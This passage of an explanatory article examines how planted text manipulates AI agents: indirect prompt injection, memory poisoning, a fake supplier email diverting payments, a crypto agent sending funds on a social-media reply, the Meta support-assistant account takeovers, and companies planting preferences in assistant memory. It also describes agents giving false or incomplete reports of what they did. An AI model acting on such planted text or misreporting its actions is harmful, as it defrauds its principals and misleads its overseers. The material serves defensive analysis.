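# Manipulated context in AI agents: unauthorised actions and misinformation

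## What an agent reads before it answers or acts

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools such as email, payments or a browser. It decides what to say and do from its context, meaning all the text the model receives when it produces its next answer or action. Some of that text comes from the people who built or use the agent, but much of the rest (web pages, emails, documents, notes from earlier sessions) may come from strangers. Someone who plants text there can change the agent's behaviour without altering the model. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) named this context manipulation. The agent may then do something that nobody entitled to direct it has authorised, tell people things that are false, or both.

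Suppose an assistant pays invoices for a small company. It can read the company's mailbox, look up what the company owes and send money from its bank account. A thief posing as a regular supplier emails the company to say that the supplier has changed banks, and gives the number of the thief's own account. Later that day, the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the invoices that are due. The assistant finds the email, sends the supplier's payment to the thief's account and reports that it has paid the supplier. The bookkeeper then wrongly believes that the company no longer owes anything.

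### Model, tools, retrieval and memory

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The context window is the hard limit on how many tokens it can take in at once. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the useful limit is often much lower, because a model's reasoning gets worse as the context grows. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) describes calls to the model as stateless, meaning that each call is independent of the one before. A model that processed an email in one call retains nothing of it in the next unless the surrounding software sends the email again.

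The software surrounding the model is called the harness. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and harness together as the agent. For every model call, the harness collects text from many places, arranges it and sends it to the model.

A tool is a program that the model can call. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists web browsing, running code, reading and writing files, mail and payments among the common ones. The model only produces a structured request containing the tool's name and some arguments (for a payment, an amount and an account number). The harness carries the request out, perhaps after asking a person to approve it. Some calls, surely including a bank transfer to a thief, have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models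 to behave, warns about such calls and gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples.

Retrieval means selecting stored documents or memories and adding them to the context. The software usually turns a query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds stored passages whose numbers are close to the query's. Closeness measures only relevance, so a false passage on the right subject can score as well as a true one.

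Lasting memory is text that is kept after a session ends. In coding agents it is often a file on disk that the harness loads into every new session. Other agents keep a larger store and retrieve a selection from it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, models agents of this second kind. Their memory system writes to its store when a session ends and retrieves from it before the next one begins.

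### One cycle of work

An agent works in a loop. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of the next action like this:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

- $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. It can be a tool call with its arguments or a message to the user, so an answer counts as an action too.
- $f$ is the language model. The dot stands for all the actions it might produce, and the vertical bar means "given".
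- $\sim$ means "sampled from". The model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and the software draws one, which is why the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.
- $p$ is the user's prompt, the request that started the task.
- $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the trajectory, the record so far: every earlier action paired with the observation that came back.
- $M_t$ is the memory that persists across tasks and sessions. Siu and colleagues put the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in here, along with user preferences and summaries of past conversations.

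Executing the action $a_t$ produces an observation $\mathrm{obs}_t$ and a new state $E_t$ of everything outside the model (the mailbox, the ledger, the bank balance). This can be written as $(E_t, \mathrm{obs}_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$, where $h$ describes how the outside systems respond. The harness appends $(a_t, \mathrm{obs}_t)$ to the trajectory and calls the model again. The loop runs until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

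For the invoice assistant, $p$ is the bookkeeper's request, and the steps might go as follows.

1. The assistant asks the ledger for invoices that are due. The observation is a list with the supplier's invoice on it.
2. It searches the mailbox for the supplier's name. The observation contains the invoice and the false notice about the bank account, and from here on the thief's account number is part of the trajectory.
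3. It calls the payment tool with that account number. The bank confirms the transfer.
4. It tells the bookkeeper that it has paid the supplier.

No component breaks down. The bank's confirmation in step 3 is accurate, since the transfer went through. The report in step 4 is false because the model combines a true observation with a false one and has no information about $E_t$ beyond the observations.

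To judge whether an action was secure, Siu and colleagues also use facts that the formula leaves out, including which sources the system has authenticated and who may access what. The model may read text *about* permissions, but its output is not conditioned on the permissions themselves. This matters a great deal for deciding when an action is unauthorised.

### Who can write to the context

The symbols $p$, $\mathrm{Tr}$ and $M$ are a compact way to write down something rather messy. Li and colleagues studied 12 widely used agents, among them Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and found that their harnesses draw on a wide range of sources, with little documentation and no common practice. The main parts, and the people who can put words into them, are these:

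- **System prompt.** The vendor or developer writes it, and the harness places it at the front of every call. Users typically cannot change it, though some agents let them customise it through configuration files. The system prompt that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses with GPT-5 runs to several hundred lines.
- **Tool descriptions.** Whoever made the tool writes its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. That may be an outside developer whom the user has never heard of. The same goes for skills, which are short instruction files for particular jobs.
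- **The user's request and the earlier conversation.** The user writes these, and so, in effect, does anyone whose text the user pastes in.
- **The agent's own earlier output.** The model wrote it, from whatever the context held at the time.
- **Tool results.** A program returns them, but a mail tool returns what the senders wrote, and a browser returns what the owner of the page wrote.
- **Retrieved documents.** Anyone who can add to the collection or edit it has a hand in these.
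- **Lasting memory.** According to *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a defence for agent memory, the host software writes entries at the user's request, and the agent also writes its own when it judges an observation worth keeping.
- **Details of the surroundings.** Many harnesses add the date and the working folder without anyone asking. Some add file names, or the notes that programmers attach to changes in their code, so whoever named the files or wrote the notes is an author too.

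Of the context that led to the wrong payment, the bookkeeper wrote perhaps one line.

How long a piece of text can influence an agent depends on where it is stored. *ContextLeak* (2026) separates the context of a single task (the request, the conversation, the record of steps) from context that carries over between tasks (memory, stored documents, the list of tools). The false email starts out in the record of steps, so a new session would begin without it. But if the assistant saves the new account number as a fact about the supplier, next month's payment also goes to the thief, who doesn't have to send another email. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to some address. An agent that saves this claim to memory may leak all later invoices instead of just one.

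Model makers try to distinguish between writers by labelling their text. In OpenAI's scheme, every message has a role: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer, user, assistant for the model's output, and tool. Instructions from a higher role override those from a lower one, and tool results have no authority unless a higher role delegates it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged, though manipulation by third parties is now listed as a separate risk. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) draws a similar distinction in different terms. It reserves the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to (Anthropic, the businesses that deploy the model, and users) and classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational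 inputs". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should note that they are there but not simply follow them.

These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. A model respects the roles because its makers trained it to, which is a weaker guarantee than a restriction enforced by software. The roles also distinguish fewer kinds of writer than the list above. OpenAI defines the user role to include both what users type and any other data that someone wants to give the model, so a "user" message may contain a good deal that no user wrote.

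### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection started as something that users did to chatbots. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer who tells a customer-service agent to disregard its orders and explain the company's confidential pricing algorithm. The agent correctly identifies the customer as its user, but wrongly lets the customer overrule someone with more authority.

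*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system is likely to retrieve. An innocent user then sets them off by asking an ordinary question. The attacker can put the text on a public web page or email it to a mailbox that a model processes. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's GPT-4-powered Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. In Bing's browser sidebar, instructions on a web page took effect even when human visitors could not see them. The researchers argued that retrieval makes these attacks possible by blurring the line between data and instructions. Both reach the model as natural language, so processing text from a stranger is a bit like running their code.

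Patlan and colleagues later showed the same thing with money. They built an agent with ElizaOS, an open-source framework popular for trading cryptocurrency, connected it to an account on the social network X and gave it a wallet. When a reply to one of the agent's posts contained a request for a transfer, the agent sent 0.001 ether on a test network. The researchers repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network, and the agent sent real funds. The sum was tiny, and the researchers were attacking their own agent. The original set-up had no safeguard to prevent a reply on X from triggering a transfer, though marking outside content as untrusted data was enough to stop this simple version of the attack.

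These authors classify attacks by which part of the context changes. They write the context as $c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$, where the terms are the user's prompt, outside data, fixed knowledge and the history of interactions. Direct injection alters $p_t$ and indirect injection alters $d_t$. They call altering $h_t$ memory injection, which is a form of what most of the literature calls memory poisoning. Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who trick a user into copying text from a web page into the chat. The text is then part of $p_t$, although the user didn't write it and may not have read it.

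Siu and colleagues object to any definition of indirect prompt injection based only on where an instruction appears. An instruction on a recipe page to bake at 350°F also comes from outside data, but an agent asked to follow the recipe should obey it. Siu and colleagues therefore count a case as indirect prompt injection only if the instruction came from a source the system has not authenticated *and* the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This seems right, though applying it requires knowing what the user's task covers.

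The false email to the invoice assistant doesn't fit neatly into any of these accounts because it contains no order. The thief makes a false claim, and the assistant relies on it while doing what the bookkeeper asked. If indirect prompt injection means planted instructions that an agent follows as though an authorised person had given them, the email doesn't qualify, though it is still planted text that manipulates the context. If the thief had added a line telling the assistant to pay at once and skip the usual checks, the email would be both indirect prompt injection and context manipulation. A model that perfectly followed Anthropic's rule, and treated everything in an email as information rather than as a command, could still pay the thief, since the new account number is information. Anthropic also asks for scepticism towards unreliable sources, but that requires the model to judge what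 to believe, which it can't do by ranking roles.

### How this differs from poisoned training data

The word "poisoning" has an older use, for attacks on the data a model learns from. In the formula, poisoned training data changes $f$, while context manipulation changes only what stands after the bar. In slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev classes poisoning as a training-time attack and notes that corrupting around 0.001% of the data can be enough to cause failures. But the attacker has to reach the data before training and then wait for someone to deploy the model. Prompt injection, as Greshake and colleagues point out, takes less skill and money and almost no control over the model. The thief in the invoice case needed only an email address. Deleting the thief's email and anything the agent saved from it removes the cause, whereas a model that has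 learned from bad data carries the fault into every context.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, treats prompt injection and "data and model poisoning" as separate risks in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranks first and poisoning ranks lower, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The top ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than the number of recorded incidents, which remains relatively low, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported. Memory poisoning, despite its name, is a form of context manipulation, because the false entry is stored in $M_t$, where someone can find and delete it, and the model itself is unchanged.

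## When an agent's action is unauthorised

An action is unauthorised if no one entitled to direct the agent has approved it, or if it breaks the agent's permissions. The invoice assistant's payment to the thief appears authorised on both counts. The bookkeeper asked for payments, the company gave the assistant a payment tool, and the money went to the account named in the supplier's latest email. The log of tool calls would look the same if the supplier really had changed banks.

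Siu and colleagues start from this difficulty. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context, so nobody can tell from the action alone whether it was a violation. Deleting a certain file is housekeeping if the user asked for a clean-up, and destruction of data if a web page gave the order, even when the two commands match down to the file's number. They write the context that matters as

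$$C_t = (p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{auth,t}, G)$$

The first four symbols are the prompt, the record of steps, the memory and the state of the outside world, as in the agent's loop. $S_{auth,t}$ is the set of sources that the system has authenticated at time $t$, such as a logged-in user or the company's own database. It excludes web pages, outside files and logged-out users. $G$ is a map of permissions. It consists mainly of a set $R$ of permitted pairs, where $(s, s') \in R$ means that $s$ may access or influence $s'$. For example, user A is paired with A's calendar but not with user B's. The agent also has its own pairs, often more than its users have.

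### Five idealised functions and four properties

To judge whether an action is authorised, one has to infer what the user wanted, what made the agent act and where that influence came from, using ordinary language or the workings of a neural network. Siu and colleagues therefore define five "oracle functions", which are assumed to give the right answer. Cryptographers similarly specify a perfect version of a protocol before building an imperfect one.

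- $H_p(p) = o_0$ extracts the user's objective from the prompt.
- $H_{Tr}(\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0)$ is 1 if the steps so far serve that objective, and 0 otherwise.
- $H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0)$ is 1 if the next action serves it, and 0 otherwise.
- $I(a_t, f, M_t, p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1})$ picks out the inputs that worked as instructions for the action.
- $L(x)$ returns the source or sources of an input $x$, which amounts to a complete record of provenance.

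In practice, a second language model can approximate the $H$ functions, though it makes mistakes. $I$ is much harder to compute. Siu and colleagues call it an open problem in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and existing methods give only coarse estimates.

The functions make it possible to state four properties. The examples come from an imaginary cooking assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients.

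- Task alignment requires that the objective is one the agent may pursue at all, and that the steps so far still serve it. It fails if the assistant, asked to order ingredients, starts browsing cookware and adds a skillet to the basket because the recipe recommends a brand of pan.
- Action alignment requires each single action to serve the objective. It fails if the assistant, asked to suggest recipes, looks up the user's medical records along the way.
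- Source authorisation requires that instructions come from authenticated sources. It fails if a line on the recipe page names one of the user's payment cards and the assistant charges that card.
- Data isolation requires information to travel only between permitted pairs. It fails if the assistant remembers user A's grocery budget and mentions it to user B in another session.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses the same four properties and maps them to the authorisation questions of older computer security. It also argues that the choice of definition determines which violations a test can detect. For example, according to Siu and colleagues, benchmarks typically reset the agent between tasks, so they miss leaks from one session to the next, as in the grocery budget case.

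An action is secure if it has all four properties. In slightly tidied notation, the combined formula is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{secure}(a_t, C_t) \iff\; & o_0 \in O \;\land\; H_{Tr}(\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(task)} \\
\land\; & H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(action)} \\
\land\; & \forall x \in X,\ \forall s \in L(x):\ s \in S_{auth,t} \;\lor\; H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(source)} \\
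\land\; & \forall s \in L(z),\ \forall s' \in D:\ (s, s') \in R && \text{(isolation)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $O$ is the set of allowed objectives, $X$ is the set of inputs that $I$ picks out, $z$ is the data that the agent passes to a tool, and $D$ is the set of places $z$ goes to. The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\forall$ mean "and", "or" and "for every".

### The oven temperature and the payment card

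The "or" in the source line allows cases like the recipe's oven temperature, which comes from an unauthenticated source but passes because $H_a = 1$. Without it, an agent could never follow a suggestion on a web page, even when the user has asked it to.

The payment card is a harder case because the formula may not classify it as a violation, although Siu and colleagues call it one. They grant that both alignment checks return 1, since the assistant is still ordering dinner and paying by card is part of that. The task and action conditions therefore hold. The source condition also holds, because it requires either an authenticated source or $H_a = 1$. The formula then classifies the purchase as secure unless the isolation condition fails.

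The problem isn't limited to this example, because the action line already requires $H_a = 1$. If the action meets that requirement, the source line is automatically true, and if it doesn't, the action has already failed. Logically, $A \land (B \lor A)$ is equivalent to $A$, so deleting the source line would never change a verdict, though the paper describes each of the four properties as individually necessary.

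If we removed the "or" and required an authenticated source every time, the card, the oven temperature and the list of ingredients would all fail the requirement. The assistant could then no longer do its job of cooking from a recipe it finds online.

One could also keep the formula and count the purchase as authorised, since the user wanted groceries and got them. But this gives up source authorisation as a separate requirement. It lets a stranger who can't change the agent's task decide how the agent carries it out, including which card it charges and which seller it buys from. Those details may be all that matters to a thief or a dishonest seller.

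A stricter reading of $H_a$ would reject the card as well. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) suggests such a reading by defining a safe action as one that accomplishes the user's intent, stays within the authority granted and is free of injected control. A purchase on a card that a web page chose would fail at least the last condition. The stricter reading would also let the line about the card, a planted order that the agent obeys, count as an indirect prompt injection. Siu and colleagues' definition requires $H_a = 0$, so their own scoring currently excludes it. However, $H_a$ would no longer be a fairly modest judgement about relevance. It would have to reflect what authority the user granted and where the idea for the action came from, so most of the difficulty of the whole problem would lie in evaluating this one function.

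Most people would probably want narrower delegation. A user who asks for a recipe from the web is willing to take ingredients, quantities and temperatures from the page, but not instructions about payment cards. The source line would then require that the source is authenticated or that an authenticated person has left *this particular choice* to it. The isolation line could have the same effect if the map of permissions listed the shop's basket and its payment service separately, and let the recipe page influence only the basket. Either change would allow the page to determine the oven setting but not the use of the card. However, someone has to write these permissions in advance for tasks that users describe in a sentence. Siu and colleagues themselves observe that explicit policies take manual work and cope badly when permission depends on circumstances. Narrower delegation still looks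 like the most workable repair, because any one tool involves fairly few choices that can do serious damage (who gets paid, who receives a message, what the agent deletes).

### A false fact instead of an order

Siu and colleagues count an input as an instruction if it caused an action. The email about the supplier's bank account gives no order, but it meets this definition because the account number caused the money to go where it did. $I$ would therefore pick out the email, and $L$ would trace it to an outside sender. The definition is broad, and they admit that it treats something that comes in degrees as a yes-or-no matter. By the same standard, the recipe that recommended a pan gave an instruction, although the paper says that no external source commanded the purchase of the skillet.

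Whether the payment is authorised then depends on whether paying the account in the email serves the bookkeeper's objective, and $H_a$ can't determine this. Two companies could have the same request, ledger and emails, but in one the supplier has changed banks and in the other a thief wrote the notice. The inputs to $H_a$ are the action, the record of steps and the objective, which are identical in both cases, so it must return the same value. If that value is 1, the theft is allowed, and if it is 0, an honest supplier doesn't get paid. Who owns the account is part of $E_t$, the state of the outside world, which belongs to the context but isn't an input to any of the five functions.

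The same objection applies to a case that Siu and colleagues say they cover. In their example, an attacker tampers with an ordering tool so that it sends the goods to another address and returns a false confirmation. They say that $H_{Tr}$ then drops to 0 because the record has departed from the objective. But a well-made false confirmation leaves exactly the same record as a true one, so $H_{Tr}$ could distinguish them only by using facts outside the record. If idealised functions may use such facts, they can detect any lie, but defining them that way gives little help to someone trying to build a check.

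False claims about permissions are easier to detect. In another of the paper's examples, an agent reads a malicious document and saves its claim that a user called Alice temporarily has administrator rights to every database. Later Alice asks for data and the agent lets her in. Checking the claim against $R$ would expose it, because $R$ doesn't depend on anything the agent has read and contains no such permission. There is no such independent record of bank accounts unless the company creates one. If it keeps approved account numbers in its ledger and lets no other source set the payee, the thief's email fails for the same reason as the line about the payment card, even though one is a statement and the other an order. A person then needs to confirm genuine changes of bank.

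Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an attack of the same kind. An email claims that a colleague's address has changed, the assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The user did ask for that email to go out, just as the bookkeeper did ask for the supplier's invoice to be paid. Both actions are unauthorised all the same. Leaving an assistant to look up an address or an account number doesn't sanction sending things to whoever supplied a false one. (A bookkeeper who read the email might have fallen for it too, and then this would be an ordinary invoice fraud.)

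Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can miss harm caused by a sequence of actions. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later open that folder to everybody, with a sound reason each time. Neither action gets $H_a = 0$, but together they expose the file. The researchers worked from 87 papers on known attacks and do not claim that their four properties are sufficient.

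### The confused deputy

In computer security, a closely related failure is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the billing data.

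The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy couldn't find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Patches made the rules complicated, and at one point the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". A new system call let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user who wants output in a file has to give the compiler the capability for that file, and an ordinary user has none for the billing file.

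In the original confused deputy case, the user gave the compiler a file name, and the compiler destroyed the file's contents by doing its normal work, without being ordered to destroy anything. The false email is closer to this case than an email full of commands would be, because the thief likewise supplied a piece of information, the account number, which the agent used in its normal work.

An agent with its own login to a company's systems is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, which couldn't determine whose authority it was using. In Siu and colleagues' example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent answers because it has access for administrative work. They class this as a failure of source authorisation, which is odd, because the employee is logged in and would pass that line of the formula. The isolation line can catch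 the failure if $L$ attributes the query to the employee, since the pair (employee, personnel database) is missing from $R$. If $L$ attributes the query to the agent, the pair is (agent, personnel database), which is in $R$, so the agent discloses the salaries.

Other writers extend the term "confused deputy" to cover attacks by strangers who plant text. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests that builders view prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than as a kind of code injection, because the technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats indirect prompt injection as a way to escalate privileges through a confused deputy. It argues that filtering out malicious text without limiting the agent's authority treats a symptom,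 and that limiting authority while ignoring who can influence the agent addresses only part of the cause. The wider usage seems fair because the agent has a permission that the person who benefits lacks, whether that person is typing into the chat or planted text on a web page.

### Excessive agency

A confused deputy can only misuse power that it has. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) describes excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. An honest mistake by the model will do as well as an attack. Practitioners have since moved it from sixth to third place in OWASP's list of risks, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. OWASP gives three causes:

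- Excessive functionality means tools or functions that the task doesn't need. A developer wants an agent to read documents, and picks an add-on that can also change and delete them.
- Excessive permissions means too much access to other systems. A tool that only reads from a database logs in with an account that can also write to it, or a tool that works for one user logs in with access to every user's files.
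- Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead with no independent check. A tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user.

OWASP's scenario combines excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An assistant summarises incoming mail using an add-on that can also send mail, and a malicious email causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The attack would fail if the add-on could only read mail, if its login were read-only, or if the user had to press "send".

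Excessive agency is a property of a system's design, while an unauthorised action is an event, so either can occur without the other. The mail assistant has excessive agency from the day the developer installs the add-on, even if nobody ever attacks it. Conversely, a company might let its assistant pay bills under fifty dollars without review, having worked out that checking them costs more than the occasional loss. That could be a sensible amount of agency, but a thief could still get a forty-dollar bill paid to the wrong account.

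In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. Meta had announced in March that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, opened a chat and told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which allowed the attacker to reset the password. The Obama White House's account was among those taken. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported, based on official filings, that the takeovers began around 17 April and affected 20,225 people. That number is an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners, according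 to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

The attackers asked for the resets in their own chats with the tool, without planting text anywhere. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a separate piece of code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. The design flaw was therefore a single fault that lasted for weeks, while each of the thousands of resets was a separate unauthorised action. In OWASP's terms, the tool had excessive permissions, because it could send a reset for any account to any address, and excessive autonomy, because nothing independent verified the request. Its function wasn't excessive, since the tool was meant to help people back into their accounts.

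Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) treats the incident as another case of Hardy's problem. It argues that much authorisation was never written into software because a human support worker would have noticed a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refused. Replacing the worker with an agent removes that check, and a more capable model wouldn't restore it. The software has to establish who is asking from the login session, which nothing said in the chat can change. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, is more pessimistic. He expects that Meta has blocked this tactic but that many others remain and "cannot be blocked as a class", so chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for the job.

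Stack Overflow's diagnosis fits Meta's explanation of this vulnerability better. A comparison of two email addresses doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is, and Meta says it will fix that check before relaunching the tool. But some people need account recovery because they have lost access to the old email address. To help them, the tool would have to verify their identity another way, and if it relied on the model's impression of a conversation, Schneier's objection would apply in full.

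### When planted text enlarges an agent's powers

Planted text usually exploits agency that an agent already has. In OWASP's scenario, the assistant could already send mail when the planted email arrived. But planted text can sometimes give an agent more autonomy. Suppose the invoice assistant normally asks before paying a new account, and a planted email leads it to save a note that the bookkeeper prefers not to be asked. The assistant then pays new accounts without asking in every session that retrieves the note. Its functions and permissions haven't changed, but it has more autonomy, which nobody at the company decided to grant.

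Whether this works depends on what enforces the confirmation step. If the payment software holds every transfer to a new account until someone approves it, the note changes nothing, just as the false claim about Alice adds no permission to $R$. If the step depends only on the model's tendency to ask first, which is guided by the text in its context, anyone who can write to memory can switch it off. It is fair to criticise such a design for excessive autonomy, since it lets the model decide when to ask, and OWASP advises putting authorisation in the downstream systems instead of leaving it to a model. The note still makes a practical difference, because once it is in memory, neither the thief nor anyone else who sends a false invoice has to get past the question for each payment.

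## When an agent's answer is misinformation

After sending the supplier's money to the thief, the invoice assistant told the bookkeeper that it had paid the supplier. This false report gave the bookkeeper no reason to call the supplier or the bank. OWASP's 2026 list of risks would count it as misinformation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's definition covers output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading, and believable enough to affect a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's actions.

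OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* warned about overreliance, where people trust a model's text too much and don't check it. The 2026 edition also covers output that goes straight into a tool call or to another agent. In that case, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", according to the edition as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

Practitioners who voted on the list ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti calls this the widest gap between the vote and the incident record. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking, so misinformation rose only from ninth place to seventh. The incident count is a poor measure of how often attackers cause misinformation, though, because the category includes many errors that nobody planted.

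### Mistakes, lies and hidden bias

Several different things can make an agent's answer misleading, and some of them overlap.

- **Hallucination** needs no attacker. The model produces something that sounds right but that it has made up, such as an invoice number that appears nowhere in the ledger.
- **A planted falsehood** is a false claim that someone has put where the agent will read it. The agent then repeats the claim or relies on it.
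- **Disinformation** is falsehood that someone spreads in order to deceive. The word describes a person's intent, so a claim can be disinformation when the thief writes it and plain misinformation when the assistant passes it on.
- **A covertly biased recommendation** favours a product or a source because of planted text that the user doesn't know about. It may not contain a single false statement.

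Someone who sees only an agent's false answer can't tell whether the model invented it or copied it from manipulated context. An invented account number looks just like one copied from a thief's email. Someone who can see the context can check whether the falsehood was planted there. If it was, it will keep misleading the agent until someone removes it.

### Summaries, omissions and machine readers

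Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, which includes the thief's notice. An accurate summary would say something like "an email in the supplier's name gives a new bank account". It would be false to write that the supplier has changed banks, and also false to write that the supplier says it has, because the notice came from the thief.

An answer should probably be judged by whether it asserts a claim or attributes it, and by whether it leaves out anything in the context that would have made a reader suspicious, such as an unfamiliar sender's address. By that standard the attributed summary is fine, even though it could lead the bookkeeper to pay the thief. A reading of "misleading" broad enough to include it would also make every accurate summary of a false document misinformation, including a fact-checker's. But attribution is easy to lose, because a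 ledger has a field for the account number and usually none for where the number came from or whether anyone checked it.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. In OWASP's example of excessive agency, a mail assistant forwards sensitive messages to an attacker while summarising the inbox. Suppose its summary is accurate but doesn't mention the forwarding. The word "incomplete" in OWASP's definition seems to fit this summary. All reports are incomplete, and nobody wants a list of every message the assistant opened, but this omission matters because a user who knew about the forwarding would do something about it.

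If the assistant's message is the only account the user gets, leaving out the forwarding implies that it didn't happen, and the answer is misinformation. One could reasonably argue that the omission isn't a fault in the answer, since the user asked for a summary of the mail and got one, if the mail program separately shows the user everything the assistant sent.

Now suppose that nobody reads the output. The assistant marks the invoice as paid, and a program that sends payment reminders takes the supplier off its list. Nobody holds a false belief at this point, so a definition based on belief would exclude the case. OWASP's definition includes it, which seems right because the supplier is still waiting for the money. However, its requirement that the output be "credible" matters very little here, since the practical question is whether the program acts on the output. An ordinary program checks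 the format of an account number and would accept an implausible one if it had the right number of digits.

Credibility makes more sense when the reader is another language model. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports debates among three agents, one of which had received misinformation. With Llama 3.3 70B on one set of questions, agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted that agent's wrong answer in the next round 32% of the time, while agents switched to the answer of a peer without misinformation 39% of the time. On a set of ethical questions, the figures for the first round of switching were 23% and 50%. The agents were somewhat resistant to the false answers, though the margins of error are wide and some of the differences could be due to chance. They still adopted false answers often enough to count as influence, even with no human in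 the debate.

### Companies that plant preferences

Companies are already trying to bias AI assistants' recommendations covertly. In February, Microsoft (2026) described web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source in future conversations. If the assistant saves this to its lasting memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button.

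Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct examples of such requests from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free tools whose makers market them as a way to get websites cited by AI, much as other tools promise a better position in search results, so some of the companies may not have thought of it as an attack.

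A recommendation can be misinformation even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a user asks for the best accounting software, and the assistant names a company whose button the user once clicked, which added an entry to the assistant's memory. The product might really be the best, but the user assumes the assistant chose it by comparing products. If the memory entry decided the answer, that assumption is false, and the answer is misleading in the same way as advice from a broker who hides a commission. One can test for this by deleting the entry and asking again to see whether the recommendation changes. Since a model can give different answers to the same context, one would have to ask many times with and without the entry to be reasonably sure.

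Microsoft doesn't report such a test. It counted attempts by dozens of ordinary companies but doesn't establish whether they worked, since it gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many recommendations changed. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. The most alarming stories on the page, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted memory, are hypothetical. The figure of 50 doesn't show how common the practice is, because the researchers looked only at links in email, and most of these buttons are presumably on web pages.

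### Poisoning a document collection

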